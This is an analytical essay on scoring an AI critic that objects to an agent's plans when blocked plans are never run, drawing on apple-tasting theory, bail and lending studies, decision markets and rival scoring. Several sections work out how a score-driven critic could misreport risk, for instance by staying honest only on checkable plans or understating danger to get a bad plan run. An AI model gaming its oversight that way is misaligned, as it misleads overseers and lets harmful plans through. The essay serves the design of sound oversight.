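Learning theorists have worked out how many mistakes a learner has to make in the apple-tasting problem, where it learns the truth only about the apples it tastes. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one each count as one mistake. For the gatekeeper, tasting is running a plan and discarding is blocking it.

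A learner that trusts its own rejections may never discover that it is wrong about them. Helmbold and colleagues published an algorithm in 2000 that tastes some of the apples it expects to be bad. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, give its formula for the chance of tasting such an apple:

√((m + 1) / t)

Here m is the number of mistakes found so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After 400 tastings and three mistakes, the learner tastes one rejected apple in ten. After 10,000 tastings and still only three mistakes, it tastes one in fifty, the same rate as the 2% draw. Each new mistake raises the rate. A gatekeeper could copy this by testing a new critic often, then less often as its warnings prove correct.

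The square root comes from balancing wasted tastings against good apples wrongly discarded. Suppose 10,000 apples will arrive, and a learner that saw the truth about every apple would wrongly discard four good ones before correcting its rule. If the learner sees only what it tastes, and tastes one rejected apple in fifty, it wastes up to 200 tastings on bad apples. It also repeats each of the four errors on about 50 good apples before a tasting exposes the error, which adds another 200 mistakes. At one in ten, the wasted tastings rise to 1,000, and at one in 500, the learner discards about 2,000 good apples. One in fifty is the best rate, with a total of about 400 wasted tastings and discarded good apples.

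This agrees with a general guarantee that *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits to Helmbold and colleagues. If a learner that finds out whether every apple was good would taste at most M₊ bad apples and discard at most M₋ good ones, a learner that finds out only about the apples it tastes can keep its expected mistakes to at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) over T apples.

Raman and colleagues then classified every problem of this type in which some rule in the learner's repertoire is always right. The number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. The √T category doesn't exist for learners that see every outcome. Two examples show why it appears here. If every variety of apple is good except one, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. If every variety is bad except one, tasting everything means a mistake on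 every bad apple, so the learner has to search for the good variety among apples it would otherwise discard. A gatekeeper whose critic objects to nearly everything is in the second position, because it has to look for a few harmless plans among many flagged ones.

When no rule is always right, learners are judged by regret, the number of extra mistakes they make compared with the best rule available. Raman and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable regret over T plans lies between √(LT / 8) and 3√(LT log T). L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that even the best non-random learner can be forced to make when it sees every outcome and some rule is always right. Because regret grows at about √T, the number of extra mistakes per plan shrinks towards zero as T increases. Going from 10,000 plans to a million, for example, produces only about ten times as many extra mistakes.

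This kind of learning doesn't strictly need random draws. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the first widely applicable method that picks its tastings by a fixed procedure. When some rule is always right, this method makes only slightly more mistakes than a randomized learner. The gap is wider when even the best rule makes k mistakes over T apples, because the randomized total grows roughly as k + √T and the deterministic total as √(kT). For 10,000 apples and k = 100, that is about 200 mistakes against 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. A fixed procedure is also a poor fit for a critic rewarded by score, because a critic that can work out which flagged plans will run has no reason to be honest about the rest.

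Two variations come closer to what a gatekeeper does. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives each item measurable features and allows one kind of mistake to count more than the other. Its learner uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks at random from the explanations that fit the data so far, favoring likelier ones, and acts as if its pick were true. It therefore tests uncertain items fairly often and rarely tests those it is confident about. With d features, its average regret grows no faster than √(dT log T). Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order in which it judges the apples. They found a fourth category, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. A gatekeeper has some freedom to choose the order if it has a backlog of flagged plans, but not if plans arrive one at a time with deadlines.

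All these guarantees assume that the learner survives its mistakes. Making 400 mistakes on 10,000 apples is a good result, but the same guarantee is worthless if the first mistake is fatal.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose an AI agent proposes a plan that might erase a hospital's only copy of its patient records. No sensible gatekeeper would run this plan as a test, so its run probability is zero. Under the full-support theorem, warnings about such plans go unscored, and the gatekeeper goes back to paying a fixed fee for them.

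A tiny positive run probability would satisfy the theorem, but it would achieve very little. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a one-in-a-million chance of running, and each would have a 0.6 chance of causing $10 billion of damage if it ran. The expected loss is $6 million, yet there's a 99.9% chance that none of them runs and the gatekeeper learns nothing. If one does run, the critic's score for it has a weight of a million.

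The gatekeeper can also give the critic a reason to misreport if it uses the reported risk to decide which plans are too dangerous to test. Suppose it exempts every plan with a reported risk above 0.95 and scores the critic 0 for those. For all other plans, it uses the weighted score with 0.84 subtracted, the version that reduced the noise. A critic that believes the risk is 0.6 expects −0.08 from an honest report and 0 from reporting 0.96, so it exaggerates. Without the subtraction, a critic can instead gain by understating the risk. If it is 99% sure of harm, it scores 0 for reporting 0.99 but expects about 0.99 for reporting 0.95, which leaves a catastrophic plan among those that may be run. The simplest fix is to settle the exemptions before the critic reports, using facts the critic can't influence, such as whether the plan can delete records that have no backup.

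Some dangerous plans have a smaller version that the gatekeeper can afford to run, such as trying the new payment software on 1% of customers. If losses and gains shrink in proportion, the 20 test runs cost $4,000 instead of $400,000. But the critic then has to forecast the results of the trial, which can differ greatly from those of full use. Suppose a fault double-charges one customer in 1,000. It would almost certainly hit someone among 10,000 customers, but a trial on 100 of them has a 90% chance of missing it. Some harms appear only above a certain scale, such as a server failure under full load.

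Another option is to run the plan and reverse it if something goes wrong. The company can refund a double charge, but it can't recall customers' card numbers once they have leaked. The harm also has to show up in time. Manapat allows 60 days for fraud reports to arrive, because cardholders may take weeks or months to notice a charge they didn't make. If the gatekeeper can undo a plan only within a day, the harm would often show up too late.

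The gatekeeper could also test the critic on low-stakes plans and assume that it is as accurate on dangerous ones. This has the same weakness as reject inference, because it applies a pattern from cases with known outcomes to cases whose outcomes are never observed. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a lender can extrapolate soundly if its decisions depended only on the information in its model, but not if unrecorded factors also mattered. They also point out that reweighting accepted applicants can't help with types of applicant that the lender has always rejected. Similarly, plans that could destroy something irreplaceable may be unlike any that a gatekeeper is willing to test.

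If a critic responds to incentives and can tell which plans are testable, it can be honest about 10,000 small plans and still say whatever it likes about the large ones, which don't affect its score. A good record on small plans shows that the critic is competent and answers honestly when someone might check.

When a plan is too risky to try, a gatekeeper can sometimes ask an expert instead. Brantley and colleagues built a system that does this when labelling text. It has a cheap, unreliable source of labels and a classifier that predicts when an expert would disagree with them. If the system skipped the expert whenever the classifier predicted agreement, it would never learn which of those predictions were wrong, so it uses the apple-tasting formula to consult the expert now and then anyway. At worst, a random check wastes the expert's time, and the same would be true if the gatekeeper sent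 a random sample of its most dangerous flagged plans to a specialist.

But unlike a test run, the specialist's opinion doesn't show what the plan does. The text-labelling experiments treated the expert's label as correct by definition. A specialist reviewing a plan to change a hospital's records, however, may miss the same flaw the critic missed or raise the same unfounded objection.

### Who bears the harm?

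So far, the gatekeeper has borne every loss in full. Suppose instead that customers bear $30,000 of each $40,000 loss and the gatekeeper ignores their share. The 12 harmful test runs appear to lose $120,000 and the eight good ones still gain $80,000, so the test seems to cost $40,000, a tenth of its real cost. The highest probability of harm at which the gatekeeper will run a plan also rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A gatekeeper that ignores customers' losses will therefore run too many tests and too many bad plans.

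In card fraud, as Manapat describes it, the cardholder disputes the charge and the card processor takes the money back from the business that made the sale. Unless someone reimburses that business, it pays for a test it never asked to join. In lending, the lender loses money when a randomly approved loan goes bad. The borrower asked for the loan, but may be left with a debt and a damaged credit record, and might not have taken it knowing that the lender's model had predicted a default.

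Compensation covers financial losses if the gatekeeper sets the money aside before the draw. It works less well for harms that money can't repair, and it doesn't replace consent. The gatekeeper can ask for volunteers when the possible victims are few and known in advance, such as a company's own staff, but it can't ask everyone who might be affected by a change to a public website. A cautious gatekeeper would give plans whose possible victims can't all be asked a run probability of zero, unless the possible harm is small and easy to fix.

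Randomness also raises a question of fairness. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) covers lending, hiring and college admissions. In its model, a panel of human auditors objects when similar people have very different chances of acceptance. This standard compares the chances, so two similar applicants who each have a 5% chance are treated equally even if only one gets the loan. But if a cut-off means that applicants with a risk score of 49 always get a loan and those with a score of 51 get one 5% of the time, an auditor who sees little difference between them will object. A curve like Manapat's, which gives flagged cases just above the cut-off the best chance of going through, narrows that gap.

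A gatekeeper that uses a critic faces a harder liability problem than one that doesn't, because the critic's report is a written record that the gatekeeper knew of the danger. If the critic put the risk at 0.6 and the plan then hurt someone, the gatekeeper can hardly call the harm unforeseeable, and the injured person may find "we ran it to check the warning" worse than an honest mistake.

### Going ahead after a warning

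Fear of liability makes it even harder to believe that a gatekeeper will let a flagged plan run when the draw selects it. The benefits of the test are spread over many later plans, but the person who approves this one will get the blame if it does harm.

It helps to agree on a budget in advance. Manapat's imaginary risk team approves $10,000 of fraud a month, so nobody has to defend each bad payment separately. His design also records every payment's score, its chance of going through, what the model would have done and what the system did. If the same record were kept for plans, an outsider could check whether a gatekeeper that claims to run 2% of flagged plans really does.

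Engineers who want a chance to stop the worst plans should inspect the plans before the draw, so they can remove any they would refuse to run. The critic can make its forecasts for the rest once it knows the result of the inspection.

The gatekeeper could also make cancelling more expensive than going ahead. If it has to pay an outside party $25,000 whenever it cancels a plan the draw has picked, it does better to run a plan that loses $20,000 on average. For the plans that could lose $990,000, the payment would have to be more than $590,000. If a plan could destroy the company, the company would make any payment it could afford rather than let the plan run.

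## Can plans that ran despite an objection serve as the test?

Some flagged plans run even without a random draw, because a manager disagrees with the objection and goes ahead. The outcome then shows whether the critic was right about that plan. Collecting this evidence doesn't require running any extra plans, since the manager would have run these anyway. But the manager chose which objections to overrule, and that choice can badly distort the critic's record.

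Suppose a critic gives each of 100 plans a 0.6 chance of doing harm, and 60 of them would do harm. The gatekeeper has information the critic lacks, such as which engineers wrote each plan, and it overrules the 20 objections that look weakest. Four of those 20 plans do harm. Judged only by the plans that ran, the critic's objections were right 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The other 56 harmful plans are among the 80 that the gatekeeper blocked, so 70% of the objections to blocked plans were right.

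A much worse critic could have produced the same record. If only 20 of the 100 plans were harmful and the gatekeeper overruled objections at random, about four of the 20 plans that ran would do harm. The test can also make a critic look better than it is. A gatekeeper that overrules objections to the most ambitious plans may pick the riskiest ones, and if 16 of its 20 do harm, the critic looks 80% accurate.

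We can't assume that gatekeepers mostly overrule mistaken objections, because bail judges often override good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see an algorithm's advice to release or detain each defendant. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The two groups had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A gatekeeper's background is therefore a poor guide to which way their choices bias the record.

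The plans that ran despite an objection can still show something narrower, which is whether overruling the objections made money. The 16 harmless plans gained $160,000 in total and the four harmful ones lost $160,000, so this gatekeeper would have done just as well by obeying every objection.

### Comparing lenient and strict gatekeepers

Many courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens after the release of some people whom stricter judges would have detained.

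Suppose three gatekeepers each receive 100 flagged plans drawn from the same pool, in which 60% are harmful.

| Gatekeeper | Flagged plans it runs | Harmful plans among them | Critic's apparent accuracy | Possible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 20 | 4 | 20% | 4% to 84% |
| **Moderate** | 50 | 22 | 44% | 22% to 72% |
| **Lenient** | 80 | 43 | 54% | 43% to 63% |

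The apparent accuracy rises with leniency, which suggests that all three gatekeepers run the safer plans first. An analyst can extend the trend to an imaginary gatekeeper that runs all 100 plans. A straight line through the moderate and lenient gatekeepers gives about 60%, which is correct, but a line through the strict and moderate ones gives 84%. The method works much better when somebody runs most of the flagged plans, which is unlikely if the critic is good.

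Angelova and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to estimate how often defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if judges had released everyone below a given risk score. They can then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called contraction that avoids extrapolating. To compare a new critic with the strict gatekeeper, an analyst would start with the 80 plans that the lenient one ran, since their outcomes are known. The critic ranks them by risk, and the analyst keeps the 20 it considers safest. If only one of those did harm, the critic would have picked better than the strict gatekeeper, whose 20 plans included four harmful ones. However, the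 lenient gatekeeper has already removed 20 plans, so the comparison somewhat overrates the critic if it would have wrongly cleared any of them. Contraction also compares only how well the critic and the gatekeeper choose plans to run, so it can't show whether a reported 0.6 should have been 0.5.

According to Angelova and colleagues, Kleinberg and others showed in 2018 that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone when the two are compared at the same release rate.

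### What the comparison assumes

The gatekeepers must receive similar plans. If the company sends its most dangerous plans to its strictest gatekeeper, the difference between gatekeepers partly reflects the difference between their plans. Assigning plans by a rota that ignores their content would prevent this.

The gatekeeper must also affect a plan's outcome only by deciding whether to run or block it. A lenient gatekeeper who assigns an engineer to watch every risky plan breaks this condition, because the same plan would do more harm under a colleague who runs it unwatched. The plans must also not affect one another, as they would if one faulty update caused the next to fail.

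Many studies that compare judges add a third assumption, called monotonicity, that a more lenient gatekeeper would run every plan a strict one runs. This fails when gatekeepers differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which judges decide negligence cases against 1,000 people, 600 of whom were negligent. The harshest judge finds 590 people liable and the most lenient finds 510, yet the most lenient wrongly condemns 180 careful people, compared with 20 for the harshest. A researcher who treats the lenient judge as a milder version of the harsh one will misread what happens to careful people. Likewise, a lenient gatekeeper could run more plans than a strict one while blocking more of the harmless ones.

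Angelova and colleagues avoid the usual form of this assumption, which they say would effectively require judges to be equally skilled. Their method still assumes that misconduct follows a pattern they can extend beyond the judges they observed. They found similar results using straight lines, locally fitted curves and a version that stopped at the most lenient judge.

A pipeline with one gatekeeper can't make this comparison, because it has no second gatekeeper to compare with the first. If the gatekeeper is a few lines of code, it applies the same limit to every plan and never overrules the critic. Its owner may have changed the limit, say from 0.3 to 0.2. Plans with a reported risk of 0.25 ran before the change, so their outcomes are on record, but plans at 0.9 never ran under either limit. The plans may also have changed in the meantime, especially if the agent that proposes them has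 learned from earlier rejections.

When a single gatekeeper decides which plans run, flagged plans that run for reasons unrelated to their merits can be a better test of the critic than those the gatekeeper chose to let through. If the blocking system fails for an hour and every plan goes through, the flagged ones are a fair sample of all flagged plans, as long as the failure had nothing to do with the plans. The same is true if a manager ignores all objections on the last day of each quarter and the plans due that day are typical. If the gatekeeper records, before seeing the outcome, why it overruled each objection, an analyst can tell these cases, which may be very few, from those where the gatekeeper thought the critic was wrong.

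Plans that ran despite an objection are a skewed sample, and standard statistical adjustments are not a reliable way to correct for that. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that these adjustments often fail when outcomes are known only for the cases that decision makers let through, even if the data include all the information the decision makers used.

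### Bounding what nobody saw

The last column of the table needs no assumption about how a gatekeeper chooses. The strict gatekeeper knows that, of the flagged plans that ran, four were harmful and 16 were harmless. If all 80 blocked plans were harmless, the critic was right four times in 100, and if all 80 were harmful, it was right 84 times. The range is 80 points wide because 80% of the flagged plans never ran. That is too wide to judge a critic by, but it reflects how little the gatekeeper knows, and it rules out both a perfect critic and one that is always wrong.

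*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains how such bounds apply to a choice between decision systems. D'Amour once advised a company that made very small loans and was considering an AI system to approve them. Where the AI was stricter than the human loan officers, he could look up whether the borrowers it would have refused had repaid. Where it was more generous, he couldn't, because the additional applicants it would have approved had never received a loan.

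Suppose the strict gatekeeper is considering a new critic that would clear 30 of the 80 blocked plans. If all 30 are harmless, switching gains $300,000, and if all 30 are harmful, it loses $1.2 million. D’Amour's formula for the width of this range, in a framework developed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, is

(1 + ℓ) × (share of plans that the gatekeeper blocked and the new critic would run).

Here ℓ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed harm, or $10,000 / $40,000 = 0.25. The width per plan is 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375 of a $40,000 loss, which comes to $1.5 million over 100 plans. A new critic that only adds objections has a width of zero, so the gatekeeper can work out exactly what it would have gained or lost by using that critic.

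Records from two gatekeepers can narrow the range further. Suppose the new critic would clear 60 of every 100 flagged plans. Of those 60, a bold gatekeeper runs 30 and finds 20 harmless and ten harmful, while a careful one runs 28 and finds 26 harmless and two harmful. The bold gatekeeper's record alone leaves 30 plans unknown, so between ten and 40 of the 60 are harmful. The careful gatekeeper found 26 harmless plans, which lowers the maximum to 34. The analyst can take the harmful count from one record and the harmless count from the other because no plan is both. Adding the two records could count some plans twice, since nobody knows how many plans both gatekeepers would have run.

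Ben-Michael and colleagues also get an exact answer to whether the critic improves the gatekeeper's decisions. The gatekeeper sees the critic's report for a random half of the plans and decides the rest without it. Suppose the gatekeeper runs 60 of every 100 plans with the report, and eight do harm. Without the report it runs 70, and 15 do harm. Because the split is random, both halves start with about the same mix of harmful and harmless plans, so the report stops seven harmful plans and also three harmless ones, since 52 harmless plans run instead of 55. The critic is worth 7 × $40,000 − 3 × $10,000, or $250,000 per 100 plans. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether any blocked plan would have done harm.

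A single human gatekeeper can run this trial. D'Amour points out that a human still makes every decision, which makes the design easier to accept where the stakes are high. However, the gatekeeper lets through harmful plans that the hidden reports would have stopped. The trial also measures the critic's overall value without scoring individual warnings, so the critic still has little reason to make each number accurate.

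### When the bias gets into the forecast

The gatekeeper's choices can also distort a forecast made before any plan runs. Suppose traders bet on whether each of the original 100 flagged plans would do harm, and the market cancels the bets on any plan the gatekeeper doesn't run. If the traders know that the gatekeeper overrules only weak objections, they should put the risk at 20%, which is correct for the plans that will run. But if the gatekeeper takes 20% as the risk of every plan and runs all 100, it loses $2 million.

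Hanson calls this decision selection bias, and it is central to a long argument about futarchy, his proposal to govern by decision markets. Dynomight objects that a price conditional on a decision also reflects the reasons for that decision. Anders_H made essentially the same point in 2015, and Oesterheld made a related one in 2017.

*Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only that the share price in each case lies within a certain range, while the board knows both prices exactly. Traders price the shares under dismissal by averaging over the situations in which the board would choose it. In Hanson's example, the resulting price is higher if the executive stays, although dismissal is better on the traders' own information. He designed this as a worst case, and he varied the relationship between the two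 prices to argue that such reversals are rare. That result applies to his model and doesn't show how often real boards know something that would reverse a market's advice.

Bolton Bailey's coin experiment on Manifold put one of Dynomight's examples into practice. Coin A had a 60% chance of heads, coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and traders learned whether B was such a coin a day before trading closed.

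A contract on B pays $1 if the market flips B and it lands heads, and the buyer gets a refund if the market flips A. If everyone responds correctly to the reveal, the market flips B only when it is sure to land heads, so the contract is worth the full dollar. Hanson allows for some chance, α, that the market flips the wrong coin anyway. The contract's value before the reveal is then

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

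At α = 0.1 this is about 93 cents. At α = 0.5, the choice of coin doesn't depend on B's type, and the value drops to the correct 59 cents. On Manifold, B's price quickly rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. That price fits an α of about one in seven. Another user tried to correct the gap by adding markets in derivatives of the two coins, but it remained.

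Dynomight had predicted the result but concedes that Bailey's prices were right by the time the market closed, because everyone then knew coin B's type. A decision based on the closing price would have been correct. So Dynomight proposed a second version in which the error lasts until the decision. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes and the same chance that the organizer reveals coin B's type.

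In 200 such markets with B priced above A, about 100 close before the reveal, and B lands heads in 59 of them. In the other 100 the reveal comes first, so the market flips B in the 59 cases where B always lands heads and refunds the bets in the other 41. Of the 159 bets that stand, 118 pay out, so the contract is worth 74 cents. Choosing B over A makes little difference here, because their true chances of heads are 59% and 60%. But if A had a 70% chance, B would still be priced higher, and a market that closed before the reveal would flip a coin 11 percentage points less likely to land heads.

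Hanson accepts that both versions produce bad prices, but calls the flaw minor. A decision maker can avoid it, he says, by deciding as soon as the prices are set or by letting insiders trade. For the second version, he would open a separate market before each possible decision, with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. A bet on flipping B now can't benefit from tomorrow's reveal, so B's price should return to 59 cents.

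The Manifold newsletter also calls the coin example artificial, because real decision makers rarely know the exact odds and rarely schedule a decisive revelation just before they choose. It then describes a test under more favorable conditions, in which Manifold's traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before trading began. The traders played whichever option had the highest price. They won four rounds to three, but a player choosing at random would have had an even chance of winning the match.

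Hanson's remedies are convincing when the last important news arrives before the price settles, but they are harder to apply when information is scattered among traders. Dynomight argues that putting the market in charge doesn't remove the problem, because each bidder can infer from a high final price that other people know something favourable. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads should bid more than 40 cents if the coin will be flipped only when the price ends above 50 cents. Hanson replies that a decision that follows directly from the price uses no information beyond it. He also admits that theory has limits when applied to human behaviour, and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

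More radical critics call futarchy parasitic, because they think traders can create the bias among themselves and profit from it at the organization's expense. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $100 million in good conditions or $60 million in bad ones, and a lavish new headquarters would waste $1 million. If traders expect the market to approve the building 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones, the company is worth $91 million on average when it builds and $68 million when it doesn't, so the market favours the wasteful building. The argument is weak because it assumes the 80% and 20%. If the price conditional on building is always higher, the company builds in bad conditions too, and approval stops being a sign of good ones. The traders' belief can survive only if their private information keeps tipping the decision towards building in good conditions and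 against it in bad ones.

The radical critics agree with Hanson and Dynomight that random decisions would fix the prices, but say that mixing a little randomness into ordinary decisions barely helps. If a coin toss decides 5% of cases, the 80% in the headquarters example falls only to 78.5%. Settling bets only on the random cases removes the bias, but the critics object that a rich contractor could then push up its own price at little risk, since its bets would rarely count. Dividing the payouts by the chance of settlement would restore the expected cost of lying, but would require very large payments.

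The equivalent of letting insiders trade is for the gatekeeper to tell the critic everything the gatekeeper knows before asking for the final report. In the first example, the critic could then report 0.2 for the 20 weaker cases and 0.7 for the other 80 without guessing what the gatekeeper might know. But at a limit of 0.2, the gatekeeper would run the 20 as cleared plans and block the 80. It would have no reason to overrule any of the 80 objections, because the critic would already have taken its information into account.

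## Can an objection be scored without running the plan?

All the tests so far require running a plan that the critic objected to. A gatekeeper that obeys every objection can still score the critic if it can compare the critic's report with something else, such as a second signal about the plan, a rival critic's forecast, a flaw the gatekeeper planted, or a verdict from a simulation or an expert.

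### Predicting a second signal

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest asking experts to forecast a proxy, meaning something observable that correlates with the outcome. In their simplest version, the proxy is a private signal the decision maker already has.

Suppose the gatekeeper has an automated scanner that shows a red or green light for each plan. It shows red for two thirds of harmful plans and one third of harmless ones. The gatekeeper hides the light and asks the critic for r, the probability that it is red. A critic that believes the plan has a harm probability of q should answer

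r = 2/3 × q + 1/3 × (1 − q) = (1 + q) / 3.

For a belief of 0.3, r is about 0.43. The gatekeeper can recover the critic's belief from r, because q = 3r − 1. The light exists whether or not the plan runs, so the gatekeeper can apply the quadratic score to r straight away, and blocking the plan doesn't affect the critic's reward. The method therefore allows a fixed decision rule without the random runs that honest scoring otherwise requires.

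The gatekeeper can then combine the forecast with the light. A red light raises the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.46, and a green one lowers it to about 0.18. With a limit of 0.2, the gatekeeper runs the plan if the light is green and blocks it if the light is red.

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two other versions for a decision maker with no signal of its own. In one, the decision maker gives a single adviser a share of the profit in return for revealing the adviser's signal, and the other experts forecast that signal. In the other, the decision maker selects two experts and pays each for agreeing with the other, with a deduction for blind agreement. The remaining experts then forecast one of those two experts' signals, which serves as the proxy. Neither version works if the people supplying the proxy collude with the people forecasting it.

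A proxy weakens the reward for honest reporting. If the critic's estimate of the risk is 0.3 and it reports 0.9, scoring it on real outcomes would lower its average payment by 0.36. Scored on the scanner, the same false report moves r from 0.43 to 0.63 and lowers the average payment by only 0.04. The gatekeeper can restore the original penalty by multiplying the payments by nine, but no multiplier helps if the scanner is as likely to show red for a harmless plan as for a harmful one.

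The more serious difficulty is that Wang and Pfeiffer assume the signals are independent and identically distributed given the truth about the plan, so their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that the scanner can't detect a certain billing fault, and shows red for one third of the plans that have it, the same rate as for harmless plans. A critic that spots the fault and puts the risk at 0.9 still gets its best score by reporting r = 1/3. The gatekeeper converts that to a risk of zero and runs the plan.

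Rewarding experts for agreeing can also fail if they share errors. Suppose half of all plans are harmful and each expert's signal is independently right two thirds of the time. Honest experts agree about the same plan 5/9 of the time. One way to penalize blind agreement is to subtract how often they agree when judging different plans, which is 1/2 here, leaving an average reward of 1/18. Two experts that object to everything get nothing, because they agree just as often about different plans. But suppose half of all plans delete files, and both experts object to exactly those plans. They always agree about the same plan and agree half the time about different ones, so their average reward is 1/2, nine times what honest experts get, even if deleting files has nothing to do with harm.

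Two critics built from the same model could fall into such a habit without communicating. Della Penna warns that separate prompts to one model can share biases, hidden state and contaminated training data, so giving the evaluators different names doesn't make them independent.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the first version with three software agents and a choice of two actions. After about five million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that saw all the signals. This shows that simple agents can learn from proxy scores. But the simulation generated its signals independently, so it doesn't test the assumption of independence, which is the one most likely to fail. They leave experiments with people to later work.

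### Two critics scored against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses a second critic as a rival. Each critic receives its ordinary score minus the other's, so the two payments always add up to zero. (With more than two critics, each has the average of the others' scores deducted.)

A lone adviser can raise its score by steering the decision maker towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict. With two equally informed advisers, such an action raises both scores by the same amount, so subtracting one adviser's score from the other's cancels the gain. An adviser can then outscore its rival only by predicting the outcome of the chosen action more accurately.

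Hudson pairs this scoring with an optimistic decision rule, under which the decision maker relies on the most favorable report about each action. Here, the gatekeeper runs a plan if either critic puts its risk at 0.2 or less. The table assumes that critics A and B both know the true risk and that the gatekeeper scores both 0 for a blocked plan.

| True risk | A reports | B reports | Plan | A's expected score | B's expected score |
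|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.6 | Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.6 | Runs | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| **0.1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | Runs | 0 | 0 |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.1 | Runs | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | Blocked | 0 | 0 |

When blocked plans went unscored, a lone critic earned 0.60 by reporting 0.2 for a plan with a risk of 0.6. Here it loses 0.16 with the same lie, because B's honest forecast scores better. The last row, where both critics falsely object, is unstable because either could gain 0.64 by switching to 0.1 and getting the plan to run. The gatekeeper doesn't have to set a fee for blocked plans, and the constant in the scoring formula cancels too.

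Hudson proves that under these rules, whenever no critic can gain by changing its report alone, the decision maker takes the action it prefers and every critic is honest about that action. This avoids the impossibility result for a single adviser under symmetric scoring, which treats all outcomes alike. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can guarantee this behavior only if it is zero-sum. Hudson values symmetry because the designer then doesn't have to write a preference between outcomes into the scoring formula.

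Warnings about blocked plans still go unscored. If the true risk is 0.6, A can report 0.99 and B 0.7, and both score 0. The rivalry does discourage exaggeration when the true risk is near the limit. Suppose the risk is 0.3 and A reports 0.99. B could make the plan run by reporting 0.2, the limit, and would lose 0.01 for its own error while A lost about 0.48. To be safe from this challenge, A must report no more than 0.4, which is as far above the true risk as the limit is below it. At a true risk of 0.6, A can safely report any risk up to 1.

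The optimistic rule conflicts with the purpose of a veto, because it blocks a plan only if both critics object. Suppose A finds a flaw and correctly puts the risk at 0.6, but B misses it and reports 0.1. The gatekeeper runs the plan and loses an average of $20,000, while A expects to gain 0.25 points for being right.

If the gatekeeper instead lets either critic block a plan, it loses its protection against false objections. When the true risk is 0.1 and A reports 0.9, A's report blocks the plan and B cannot expose the lie. A critic that knows it is less accurate than its rival would then object to every plan, because a blocked plan scores 0 and it expects to lose on plans that run.

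Hudson proves that averaging the reports works for two critics when the decision maker maximizes expected value. But the proof requires that each critic can outweigh the other's false pessimism. Critics can't always do this when they forecast only the risk of running a plan. If critic A reports a risk of 0.9, critic B can't bring the average below 0.45 even by reporting 0, so the plan stays blocked.

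The theorems also assume that all the critics have the same information. Suppose A knows that a plan's risk is 0.3, while B has seen less and reports 0.6. If A is honest, the gatekeeper blocks the plan and A scores 0. If A reports 0.2, the plan runs, and A expects to beat B by 0.08 because A's report is still closer to the truth. A better-informed critic therefore has a reason to understate the risk of a bad plan so that it runs and the critic can outscore the others. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

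Hudson's experiments used a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson designed the training so that the model could learn how its forecasts changed the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the model's accuracy across all actions first improved and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving, including when the model competed against a slightly different version of itself. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation from a model that had already learned it. But the decision maker chose partly at random, giving every action some chance, so the main experiments don't show how well the method works with a firm veto.

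Hudson also describes a more limited form of random testing. The decision maker randomly tests only the actions it would be willing to test if it knew their true probabilities, and equally informed critics still have a strict incentive to be honest about those actions. For example, the gatekeeper could run 2% of plans with a reported risk between 0.2 and 0.3 and none above that. A single critic could exaggerate the risk to avoid the test. With two critics, the lower report decides whether a plan can be tested, so if only one exaggerates, it loses to its rival.

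### Plans with planted flaws

A gatekeeper can also mix in test plans with flaws it planted itself. Because it knows the flaws, it can score the critic on those plans as if they had run, then discard them.

Many airports test luggage screeners with software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners notice. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can work again.

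The researchers asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 24% looked wrong in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these faults. These faults were far more common when the software added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

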